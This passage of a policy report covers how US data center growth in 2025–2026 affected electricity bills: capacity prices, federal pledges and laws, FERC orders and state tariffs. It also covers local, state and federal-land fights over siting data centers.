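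The main exception was PJM. POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* reports the study's finding that forecasts of data center demand contributed to the jump in capacity prices there. In the year to October 2025, residential rates rose 18.4 percent in Maryland and 17.5 percent in Pennsylvania, the largest increases in the country. Most utilities in those two states own no power plants, so they buy capacity in the market and pass the cost on to customers. Virginia's main utility, Dominion Energy, owns its plants, and its customers saw only minor effects, although the capacity price in their zone rose 798 percent.

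By a rough calculation, a home that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak, an assumed figure, would have paid $2.64 a month for capacity at the 2024/25 price and $24.62 at the next year's, an increase of $22. In June 2025 New Jersey's utility board reported increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month and called PJM's capacity prices "the main driver". The calculated increase is close to the reported ones, but data centers caused only part of the jump in capacity prices, since older power plants were also closing.

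Bills have risen less since the auction price reached its cap. Maryland's consumer advocate expects customers of Pepco, a large utility, to pay $2.50 more a month in 2026/27, and customers of BGE, another large utility, to pay $3.36 less after credits.

Outside PJM, the five-year comparison may be too early to show the full effect, because most of the largest AI sites opened in late 2025 or later and utilities recover the cost of new plants gradually. Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark* (2026), published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, estimates that Mississippi customers had paid about $38 million by March 2026 for investments related to data centers. It also notes that confidential contracts hide what the data centers contribute. Without that figure, nobody outside the utilities can tell whether Mississippi households have lost or gained overall.

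Regulators can also lower household bills by charging data centers more. One Oregon utility raised its data center bills by 30 percent and cut residential costs by 1.3 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans*. Even a steep increase for data centers may lower household bills only slightly when a utility has to spread the money over many homes.

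### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" the generation their data centers need and to pay for all the power lines and other delivery equipment. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not", according to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026).

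This last promise covers the bottom row of the invented example. The promise on generation covers the capacity market, if the companies keep it. The American Public Power Association gives the wording as "new or otherwise additive" generation. A restarted reactor, like the Three Mile Island unit whose output Microsoft is buying, would presumably count. A contract with a plant that is already running would not, because it would leave less supply for everyone else.

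The pledge is voluntary, with no audits, no penalties and no agreed method for calculating whether a company has paid enough. Trevor Higgins of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, called it a "vague and largely meaningless effort" in the Los Angeles Times' *Top tech companies sign Trump’s pledge to provide their own power*. The pledge also gives little guidance on who must pay at a site with several companies. The signers promised to pay for "their data centers", but the Abilene campus could count as either Oracle's or OpenAI's. Neither Crusoe, the campus's developer, nor CoreWeave signed in March.

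The White House expanded the pledge in July, as Patel reported in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (2026). By October the signers included utilities such as American Electric Power, Dominion and Exelon. Their participation matters because a utility profits from what it builds, and may otherwise be willing to build for one customer at other customers' risk.

A voluntary pledge can still have some legal use. Mondaq's *The New Political Economy of Data Center Power* suggests that consumer advocates could cite it in state rate cases as the industry's own standard, even against a developer that never signed it. The US Energy Department already cited the pledge in October, in a filing with the federal electricity regulator arguing that data centers should pay for the power plants PJM needs. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports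 that this was apparently the department's first such filing in at least five years.

### What the federal regulator has ordered

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity markets and interstate transmission, the long-distance movement of power over high-voltage lines. State commissions regulate retail rates, the prices utilities charge their final customers. Most of a data center's bill therefore depends on state decisions, but FERC controls some of the largest costs that go into it.

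On June 18, 2026, FERC issued six "show-cause" orders, one to each regional grid operator under its authority. The orders gave FERC's preliminary view that the operators' rules for new customers of 50 megawatts or more might be inadequate, and told each operator to defend its rules or propose better ones. Each had to address five points:

- how quickly and clearly it studies a large customer's request for service
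- how it prevents other customers from paying for upgrades that a large customer needs
- what it charges a data center that sits beside its own power plant
- whether a customer that agrees to use less power when the grid is strained can connect sooner
- whether it studies new power plants together with the large customers near them

In its order to PJM, FERC asked for a standard contract under which the large customer bears the cost and risk of the upgrades, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). The contract matters most when a project fails, because the utility can then collect from the company that asked for the equipment.

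The operators had until July 20 to report how they would secure enough generation and until August 17 to answer the rest, with extensions available. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them, Howland reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026). All six have now proposed new rules. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the proposals use similar tools, such as deposits and contracts to recover costs, but differ by region on who pays, who must cut back their power use and whether a project must bring its own power.

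The orders do not apply to the main Texas grid or much of the Southeast (National Law Review, 2026), so they do not cover two of the six flagship sites, Abilene and Microsoft's Atlanta site. The other four are in the regions of PJM or its western neighbor, MISO, but the new rules will mostly affect customers that have not yet connected.

### PJM's failed plan

PJM has the most urgent problem. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. Its July 2026 auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of the capacity PJM wanted for 2028/29, even at the highest price its rules allowed. That month its board announced a package of measures, and FERC blocked or delayed the most important of them.

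One proposal was for PJM, the regional grid operator, to make a special purchase of up to 6,831 megawatts of new supply, on contracts of up to 15 years. PJM would have divided the cost among local utility areas and then among all the electricity suppliers in each area, so households would have paid alongside the data centers. Buying the full amount at the maximum average price of $555 per megawatt-day would cost $1.38 billion a year.

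On September 29, FERC accepted much of the design but suspended it for five months, chiefly over who would pay. It agreed that areas with fast-growing demand might reasonably pay more, but doubted that PJM had measured that growth correctly. PJM's measure might miss data centers already included in its baseline forecast, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). PJM said it would file a revised plan by October 29.

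PJM, the grid operator, also wanted rules that would let it cut off large customers before others during a shortage if they had not brought enough new generation of their own. FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9 because it found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It let PJM keep only a registry of large customers.

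The rejected rule would have given data centers a strong reason to pay for new plants. It would also have let PJM, an unelected grid operator, decide which businesses in 13 states lose power first. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, thought data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but he wanted state regulators to write the rule. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that PJM expects a shortfall from 2027, which leaves the states little time to write one.

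On November 16, PJM answered the June order with a different proposal. It would study new data centers and power plants in a single 12-month process, about twice as fast as now. But PJM doesn't expect to open the first application window until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Even if FERC approves the plan, the first studies will finish around the end of 2028.

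### From an optional standard to a law

The House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act on September 16, 2026, by 417 votes to 3. Under its standard, a customer of 100 megawatts or more would pay for the generation, transmission and distribution equipment it needed, and would give a financial guarantee before the utility started work. But the bill required state regulators only to consider this standard, so a state could still reject it.

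That was why opponents called the bill toothless. On September 30 the Senate voted 57 to 43 to advance it, three short of the 60 votes needed, with only four Democrats in favor. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said, "They want it optional, which means zero" (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). Democrats also objected to the timing, five weeks before the midterm elections, because the bill's main Senate sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was in a close race.

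Husted replied that the bill would protect families from higher electricity costs while keeping the United States competitive in AI. Other Republicans pointed out that almost every House Democrat had voted for it and accused Senate Democrats of blocking a protection that both parties supported. Townhall's *Senate Democrats Block Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) gives a conservative account of this criticism. The best defense of the bill is that states already set retail rates, and many were already writing similar rules.

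Democrats preferred the GRID Savings Act, from Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, which would have made large data centers pay for grid upgrades, but only for transmission, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. The Senate bill would have been binding, but it covered fewer kinds of cost than the House bill.

Congress soon combined the two approaches. Heinrich and three other senators had written the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA, which mainly speeds up permits for energy projects. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. Most House Democrats voted against it, largely because it weakens environmental review.

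Section 2107 of the new law bars utilities from passing the added retail cost of serving a data center, including generation, transmission and local distribution, on to other customers. Contracts or rates must keep the data center responsible for that cost even if the company leaves early. States may also charge a data center more than it costs to serve and use the surplus to lower other customers' bills. As introduced, the protections applied to data centers of 20 megawatts or more, counting sites under common ownership together, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026).

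To find the added cost, regulators must ask what the utility would have avoided spending if it had not agreed to serve the data center. PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law* (2026) gives the example of a utility that must replace a worn-out transformer anyway for $10 million, but needs a larger one costing $16 million to serve the data center. The data center should pay the extra $6 million. In practice the utility and the data center will argue over whether the old transformer needed replacing, and the utility has most of the information.

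The law also directs FERC to revise its 1994 policy on transmission prices. Under that policy, a utility could generally charge a customer the higher of its share of the existing network's cost or the cost of the upgrade it needed, but not both. The new rates are to reflect the cost of the existing network and a reasonable share of the added cost. The second and third rows of the table show this difference in the invented example. FERC has 90 days to propose a rule and another year to finish it, so the change may not take effect until early 2028.

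The office of Heinrich, the bill's sponsor, cites an estimate that the law could make data centers contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). If households would otherwise have paid all of the extra $3.5 billion a year, the law would save the average American household at most about $27 a year. The annual cost of PJM's capacity market has risen by about $14 billion, four times that $3.5 billion, for customers in only 13 states and Washington, D.C.

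The new law's effect on capacity prices is much less certain. A substation beside a data center is clearly a cost of serving it, but a higher auction price comes from the combined demand of hundreds of customers in several states, and a utility that pays it may serve none of them. A regulator could calculate what the price would have been without each data center, but the result would depend heavily on assumptions about which plants would have stayed open. If regulators leave out the auction price, the law will not cover the largest effect on bills measured so far.

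### Special rates for large customers

States began to act well before Congress did. A large-load tariff is a set of prices and contract terms that a utility offers only to very large customers. In November 2025 a public database listed 66 such tariffs and service rules at 51 utilities in 34 states. Regulators had approved 36 of the tariffs and rules. These tariffs turn the pledge's promises into terms a utility can enforce.

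Virginia has the largest data center market in the world, and Dominion Energy serves about 450 data centers there, according to Compute Law Blog. The State Corporation Commission, which regulates Dominion's rates, created a new customer class, GS-5, that starts in 2027. It also changed how Dominion divides its costs among customers and required a formal queue for new connections.

GS-5 covers customers that need 25 megawatts or more. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity, even if they use less. A company that contracts for 1,000 megawatts but draws only 400 would pay for 850 megawatts of transmission and distribution capacity and 600 megawatts of generation capacity.

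In the invented example, these minimums would protect households well from the cost of an idle grid upgrade, because the data center would still pay $42.5 million of the $50 million a year. It would pay only $180 million of the $300 million for the power plant, and the utility would have to recover the other $120 million elsewhere. The lower minimum for generation makes sense because a utility can sell a plant's output to other customers, while a substation built for one data center is of little use to anyone else. But if several AI companies cut back at once, the utility might struggle to find buyers for so much power.

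The minimums protect other customers only while the contract lasts and the company can pay. A shorter contract ends before a 20-year debt is repaid, and a developer's subsidiary with no assets can go bankrupt. Guarantees from a parent company or a bank therefore matter as much as the percentages, especially for projects that depend on OpenAI's rent. These rates also don't apply to the capacity market, so a data center in Ohio can pay its own utility's costs in full and still raise the price for a household in New Jersey.

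### The turn to on-site gas

A company that builds its own power plant can avoid many of these disputes and much of the delay. All four companies have or plan sites that rely on gas plants built alongside them. Meta's tents in Ohio have adjacent gas plants, and Microsoft and Amazon are linked to large gas projects in Texas. The clearest example is OpenAI's Stargate Frontier, a campus Vantage is building in Shackelford County, Texas.

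The power company VoltaGrid first had a permit for 210 gas engines at the campus, with 709 megawatts of capacity. In November 2026 Texas replaced it with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The finished campus should need about 2 gigawatts, so VoltaGrid would have almost 30 percent to spare. A campus that does not rely on the grid needs spare engines to cover repairs and breakdowns, and its owner has to pay for them.

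On-site gas saves much time. Another Texas developer applied on December 23, 2025, for a permit for 206 generators totaling 519 megawatts and received it on January 14. Under PJM's new proposal, a data center could not apply until late 2027. Other customers also don't have to pay for new power lines when a plant is off the grid. If OpenAI left Stargate Frontier, VoltaGrid and its lenders, not ratepayers, would bear the loss on the engines.

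The savings for other customers are smaller when the site stays connected to the grid. Abilene has a 360-megawatt gas plant but needs about 1.2 gigawatts, so most of its power has to come from elsewhere. In December 2025, FERC ruled that in PJM's region even a data center beside its own power plant must help pay for keeping supply and demand in balance from moment to moment and for restarting the system after a blackout. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* explains that such a site benefits from both services even when it is drawing no power from the grid.

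On-site gas still produces emissions. GW Ranch, a planned 7.65-gigawatt complex in West Texas, has a permit to release up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, nearly 5 percent of Canada's total, according to Baddour in *Country’s Largest Air Pollution Permit Issued to Power Plant for Data Centers*. At the same rate per gigawatt, Stargate Frontier would release 8 to 9 million tons a year if it ran constantly at 2 gigawatts. GW Ranch's permit also allows more than 12,000 tons a year of soot, carbon monoxide and other regulated pollutants, which mostly affect people living nearby.

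Nearby residents may learn about a plant late. Truthout's *Texas Is Fast Tracking AI Data Center Construction Using a Permitting Loophole* reports that Texas regulators have let some data centers start with minor air permits, which are the kind a dry cleaner needs and involve little review and often no public notice. One woman in Abilene learned of the Stargate project after construction began, and its gas plant is now about 500 yards from her house.

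On-site plants also add to demand for gas. Texas has permitted about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas generation for data centers. If all of it ran constantly at 40 percent efficiency, it would burn about 5 billion cubic feet a day, roughly 5 percent of US gas production. That would tend to raise the price for households that heat with gas and for utilities that burn it to make electricity. Customers could therefore still pay, through higher gas prices, some of the cost that on-site plants take off electricity bills.

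In November only about 3 gigawatts of these plants' permitted capacity was running or under construction, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. Many developers have a permit but no customer, so the effect on gas prices will probably be much smaller than if all 26 gigawatts were built. Stargate Frontier is further along than most, with all ten of its buildings under construction.

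### Who should set the rates?

Ratepayers are better protected in some states than in others. A state that wants data centers has a reason to offer them cheap electricity and tax breaks, and its utility commission may be reluctant to demand guarantees that a neighboring state does not. Costs also cross state borders through markets such as PJM's, so no state can fully protect its residents on its own. These are the main arguments for giving the federal government more power.

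Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, has proposed the most far-reaching version. His No Harm Data Centers Act would give FERC sole authority to approve the retail rates that many utilities charge data centers above 50 megawatts. Those rates would have to cover the full cost of the power plants, transmission lines and local equipment the data centers need, and the utilities could not shift any of that cost to other customers.

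The bill excludes electric cooperatives, utilities owned by states or cities, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Greg Landsman Wants Federal Rules on Data Center Power Costs* (2026). It would not apply to electricity rates in Memphis, where the largest known AI data center stands, because the city owns its utility, which buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority.

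Landsman describes the plan as more modest than its text. Asked in December why Washington should set these rates, he said that it would not, and that state regulators would carry on while FERC enforced national standards with fines of up to $15 million a day. But Saxena (2026) points out in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that the text grants FERC "sole authority to approve rates and charges" for the sales it covers. Under the text, state commissions would lose the power over some of their largest customers that they would keep under his description.

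State regulators say they already have the authority and tools to allocate transmission costs to large customers. Their national association made that argument to FERC in April, though not in response to Landsman's bill. A state commission sees a utility's whole budget and can decide how a data center's payments should affect everyone else's rates. FERC would set one group's rates while the states set the rest. If the two used different estimates of a utility's costs, the utility could recover the same costs twice or fail to recover some of them.

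The new federal law sets a minimum that every state must meet, but it leaves retail rates to the state commissions and lets them charge data centers more. This seems the better design for lines and substations, because their costs mostly stay within one utility's territory. It is weaker for the capacity market, where only FERC can approve the rules and the states have to agree on which customers lose power first. Landsman plans to fold his proposals into a single larger bill in the Congress that begins on January 3, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

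## Who can refuse a data center?

In the United States, the power to refuse a data center is divided among local, state and federal governments. Towns and counties control the use of private land through zoning. States issue environmental permits and oversee connections to the grid, and federal agencies lease out federal land. A project on private land usually needs approval from both the local government and the state, so either can stop it.

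| Body | What it controls | A refusal or pause in 2026 | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town or county | zoning, local tax deals | voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned four rezonings | build under another jurisdiction |
| State environmental agency | air pollution and stormwater permits | Texas stopped issuing permits in September | wait, or build in another state |
| State utility regulator and grid operator | connection to the grid | Texas paused connections in August | build a power plant on the site |
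| Federal land agency | leases and rights-of-way on federal land | an appeals board halted a project in Nevada | amend the application and try again |

Zoning gives small communities a lot of power over data centers. A large campus needs hundreds of acres, often farmland, which the developer must ask the local council to rezone for industry. In Ohio, residents can collect signatures to force a public vote on the council's decision. Wilmington's council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February 2026, and in November about 80 percent of voters voted to reverse it, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026). By then the developer's deal had reportedly already fallen through.

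Towns have less power to refuse a data center once the project has its final approvals, because state law often protects it from rules adopted later. This protection is known as vested rights. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) adds that finished sites may become more valuable, because new limits reduce new competition and raise rents. Local resistance could therefore strengthen the companies that already hold approved sites with a power supply, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

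### The votes of November 3

Lundry, who built a website to track local data center measures, counted 47 of them in 10 states on the day of the midterm elections. The side that wanted restrictions won 46. National Law Review counted 41 measures, of which that side won 40. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

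Most results were lopsided. Across all 47 measures and roughly 260,000 votes, 73 percent went to the restricting side. Support was strongest where the question was most direct:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on allowing data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |

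The other 20 include bans on data centers above a certain size or power demand. A 25-megawatt cap was the most common approach, especially in the Midwest. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, 25 megawatts would run about 8,700 GPUs, compared with about 400,000 at Abilene itself. This cap rules out every flagship AI site but still allows an ordinary data center. Critics say the threshold has no clear technical basis and is hard to measure.

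The measures also varied in strictness. One of Maine's pauses lasts only 180 days. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

These votes are poor evidence of national opinion, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. They also came late in a larger movement. More than 500 counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centers in 2026, and the tracking group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that were interrupted in the first quarter (The New Republic's *Trump Expands His Plan to Have Data Centers Take Over Public Lands* (2026)). Some of the interrupted projects may only be delayed.

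Companies sometimes drop data center plans without a formal refusal. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reports that Amazon abandoned plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia after a public outcry, and that the land will now go to housing.

### How much the issue weighed with voters

National polls, which don't rely on self-selected towns, also show opposition to data centers. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Data centers were "crucial" to the congressional vote of 23 percent and a "major" factor for another 33 percent (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Most Republicans in a CBS News exit poll were also opposed, though they still mainly voted for Republicans (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

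An August survey of 1,000 adults found lower opposition, at 65 percent. Opposition was 76 percent among Democrats, 67 percent among independents and 52 percent among Republicans. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the survey's researchers, also reports the reasons people gave in their own words. The most common was the environment (28 percent), followed by quality of life (15 percent), distrust of AI and its industry (13 percent) and utility costs (10 percent).

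That order fits poorly with Lundry's view that the midterms were an election about affordability, in which data centers were the part voters could see. People often give only one reason when they answer an open-ended question, so the survey probably understates how many worry about their bills. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that cheaper electricity would win over most opponents.

It is harder to tell whether data centers changed the result. Voters ranked prices, corruption and the state of democracy higher among their concerns. In the August survey, opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 percent to 25, and the link held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey of voting intentions cannot show whether opposition to data centers moved these voters toward the Democrats or they were already leaning that way.

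Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Whatever the reason they won, they will have power over the industry, because their states contain Stargate's Abilene campus, Meta's Prometheus, Microsoft's Atlanta site and the land for OpenAI's 10-gigawatt campus.

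### What a town gives up by refusing

Supporters of data centers begin with tax revenue, which can be very large for a small town. Sulphur Springs, Texas, made a deal with the developer MSB Global that would bring in at least $100 million a year, nearly three times the town's budget (Heatmap's *An Energy Developer Is Fighting a Data Center in Texas*). The obstacle was a private company, Vistra. It now owns a mining firm that had given the town the land on condition that nobody generate energy on it, and it refused to waive the condition. The town sued, and the state attorney general's office sided with the town.

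Abilene is a better test because most of its campus is running. Oracle representatives have said the site will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run it at about 100. Oracle representatives have also said the city will collect about $30 million a year even after a tax abatement. That is about 0.1 percent of the site's estimated capital cost each year. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the city's sales tax revenue through May was 34 percent higher than a year earlier, and that rents have risen by nearly 50 percent. The campus has benefited shopkeepers and landlords, partly at tenants' expense.

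The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calculates that a single development supports 5,200 jobs and adds $400 million a year to a state's personal income during two years of construction. Most of those jobs end when construction is finished. TechRadar's *The US wants to fill thousands of acres of public land* reports that some developers now offer individual households tens of thousands of dollars in return for their approval.

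A town that owns the site can also earn rent, which matters to a place with few other sources of income. In CBS News polling from earlier in 2026, more people thought a data center would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt.

Local vetoes also have drawbacks beyond the towns that use them. If every community refuses, companies will build abroad or where resistance is weakest, which may be a place with an inadequate grid or little water. The opposing argument is that only the town that approves a site collects taxes from it, while neighboring towns also bear the noise, traffic and demand for water.

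### What residents know when they decide

A developer often asks local officials, and sometimes the utility, to sign a nondisclosure agreement before it shares its plans. The agreement covers details such as the company's name and the site's power demand and water use. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, because landowners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying, and rivals would learn where the company planned to build. But officials who have signed cannot answer the first questions residents ask. By the time the plans become public, the council may have spent months negotiating and may be about to vote.

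In Tucson, Arizona, officials and a utility signed nondisclosure agreements over a proposed data center, and residents learned of it only later. Packed public meetings then helped persuade the city council to reject the project. The city could block it only within city limits, however, so the developer revised its plans and went ahead under the county's authority. Construction is under way, according to the opinion article *Voters rejected data centers. Washington should listen*.

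Some Texas lawmakers have proposed making all agreements between data centers and municipalities public (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Texas regulators have drafted a standard grid contract that would require large customers to disclose their water and energy use. Publishing the agreements would help other towns bargain by showing them what earlier towns had obtained, but it would do little for the town making the agreement unless the terms were published before its vote.

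### The Texas pause

A state can stop far more projects at once than a town can. On August 3, 2026, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centers that wanted to connect to the grid. That prompted ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, to stop approving power for new data centers of 75 megawatts or more the same day. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was complete.

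In October, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some construction permits were still going through during the second pause. The agency suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and asked for applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

Abbott lost reelection to Democrat Gina Hinojosa on November 3. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. By November 16 the agency was issuing permits again, though ERCOT's findings were not due until December 10. The first permit after the restart appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site.

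National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by November 28 that Texas had ended its grid pause, despite headlines that the state had lifted a freeze on more than 1,800 projects. Those projects are requests to connect to the grid. They total 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. In September, ERCOT had already excluded 373 projects totaling 302 gigawatts from its first group study.

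Ending the pause on air permits while the pause on grid connections continues favors developers who generate their own electricity, because they need an air permit but can do without a grid connection. This pushes companies further toward building gas plants on site.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and has promised an immediate moratorium that would last until lawmakers pass stricter rules. Abbott started and ended the permit pause by instructing the agency, so Hinojosa could probably start another the same way. Withdrawing permits already issued would be much harder, and Tom's Hardware reports that developers are hurrying to get permits before January.

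New York has imposed a one-year halt on projects above 50 megawatts, and Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centers. Pennsylvania requires local approval before the state gives its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026).

### Federal land as a way around

In the western states, a developer who meets resistance can look for federal land, which makes up 80 percent of Nevada. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* explains that local zoning laws generally do not apply to infrastructure on federal land. The states keep some leverage. Both candidates for governor of Nevada in 2026 said that a data center on public land would have to follow state rules on water and energy costs or lose its tax abatements.

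The executive order of July 2025 that sped up permits also directed three federal departments to find sites. The Energy Department moved first. It had already identified 16 candidates on its own land, chose four of them the day after the order, and invited companies to submit proposals that autumn (Mondaq's *Department of Energy solicits proposals for AI data centers and co-located power* (2025)). One of the four is in Paducah, Kentucky, where a developer has proposed a $100 billion, 1.8-gigawatt campus. The Army and Air Force are offering unused base land in Texas, Utah and Alaska, according to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*. The agencies can do all this under their existing leasing powers, without a new law.

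The most disputed land belongs to the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the Interior Department agency that manages more land than any other federal agency. On October 20 the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, counted 35 pending or active applications covering more than 24,000 acres in Arizona, Idaho, Nevada, Oregon, Utah and Wyoming. They included 17 data center campuses and 13 related projects such as power lines, pipelines and roads (CNA's *At least 17 data center campuses proposed on US public lands*). ProPublica (2026) counts about 15 data centers and 17 related projects, a similar total classified differently.

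At least 91.3 million acres of Interior Department land, an area about the size of Montana, could host data centers, according to an estimate based on a US Geological Survey study, *Colocating artificial intelligence data centers with energy infrastructure on Federal public lands* (Whipple, Kurth and colleagues, 2026). The present applications cover less than 0.03 percent of that land.

The applicants that reporters have named are smaller developers, such as Copia Power and the nuclear startup Valar Atomics, not OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. These developers would need a large company as a tenant. Valar's plan for a campus of 9,000 acres or more in Utah also depends on small nuclear reactors. Many of these proposals are probably as speculative as the requests in the Texas queue.

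Local governments may learn late about data centers proposed on public lands. In September, when The Washington Sun reported on the first 12 proposals, officials and advocates in at least five of the six states did not know about them, and BLM had not posted them on its website (Truthout's *There Are 0 Data Centers on Public Lands* (2026)). Journalists filed 39 requests for BLM's records that month (Law Street Media's *Reporters Probe Trump’s Plan for Data Centers on Public Lands*). Only three requests had come in before September.

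### Boulder City

The first test came beside Boulder City, Nevada, a small town near Las Vegas. Townsite Solar 2, an affiliate of a Houston hedge fund, had held a federal right-of-way since 2023 for a solar plant with batteries. In May 2026 the city's planning commission recommended rejecting the company's plan for a data center on city land, and the company withdrew it. On June 26 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) allowed the company to build a data center on 88.5 acres of federal land instead.

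BLM reused the solar plant's environmental study instead of doing a new one, because it considered the data center "essentially like" the plant. The company now proposes four buildings of 300,000 square feet each. According to its plans, construction could require up to 500,000 gallons of water a day for a year and a half. The city manager said the city might have to provide police, fire and emergency services, and that BLM had never asked about the cost.

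The company says it sent plans to BLM and the city at the same time, in January 2025, though opponents often describe the federal application as a response to the city's refusal. If the company's account is correct, it was pursuing two routes to approval from the start, and the city could have blocked only one of them.

Boulder City and environmental groups appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel inside the department that reviews BLM's decisions. In September the board temporarily halted the project. Judge David Gunter wrote that the opponents would "likely prevail" in their demand for new environmental studies and public input, and found that the public interest in building data centers quickly did not outweigh an open examination of their effects (KUNC's *In Nevada, a data center planned on public land is temporarily halted* (2026)).

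BLM then asked the board to set aside the agency's approval so that it could review the application again. Boulder City opposed the request because it did not commit BLM to an environmental assessment or to consulting anyone, and because granting it would lift the halt (KTNV, *Bureau of Land Management asks court to revisit Boulder City data center*, 2026). In October the approval was nevertheless set aside for further review. A month later nearly 71 percent of the city's voters rejected data centers on a large area of city-owned land, but the vote does not bind BLM.

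The company says it would bring its own power, use no drinking water for cooling, impose no costs on the city and set up a fund to lower residents' electric bills (KTNV's *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight*). The opponents have won a delay and probably a proper study, but neither gives them a veto. Federal environmental law requires an agency to examine a project's effects but lets it approve the project afterward.

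### Energy limits the federal sites

A large area of land is not necessarily a usable site for a data center. *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026), from the policy research institute RAND, assesses 12 sites that the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) had offered for lease and compares them with 17 Energy Department sites. It also estimates what it would cost, in today's money, to power a 1-gigawatt data center at each of 31 locations, including some from private industry. The researchers modeled four combinations of power sources and varied the data center's size, borrowing costs and cooling needs to see whether the ranking changed.

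Nearly every site lacked enough existing generation for a gigawatt data center, and the energy equipment would cost about as much as building the data center. A federal lease therefore removes the zoning obstacle but not the more expensive problem of supplying power. Sites in the Southwest did best in most scenarios and several in the Northeast were consistently near the bottom, but no site came first under all conditions. BLM land is often worse placed than these sites, because much of it is remote and has neither electricity nor water.

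RAND also ran a workshop in which 14 federal and industry participants worked through an imagined crisis at a federally approved data center. In the scenario, local opposition, lawsuits and disputes over infrastructure grew into overlapping legal, political and security problems that threatened the project. An exercise this small cannot show how likely that is, but Boulder City has already had local opposition and lawsuits.

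### What the next Congress could do

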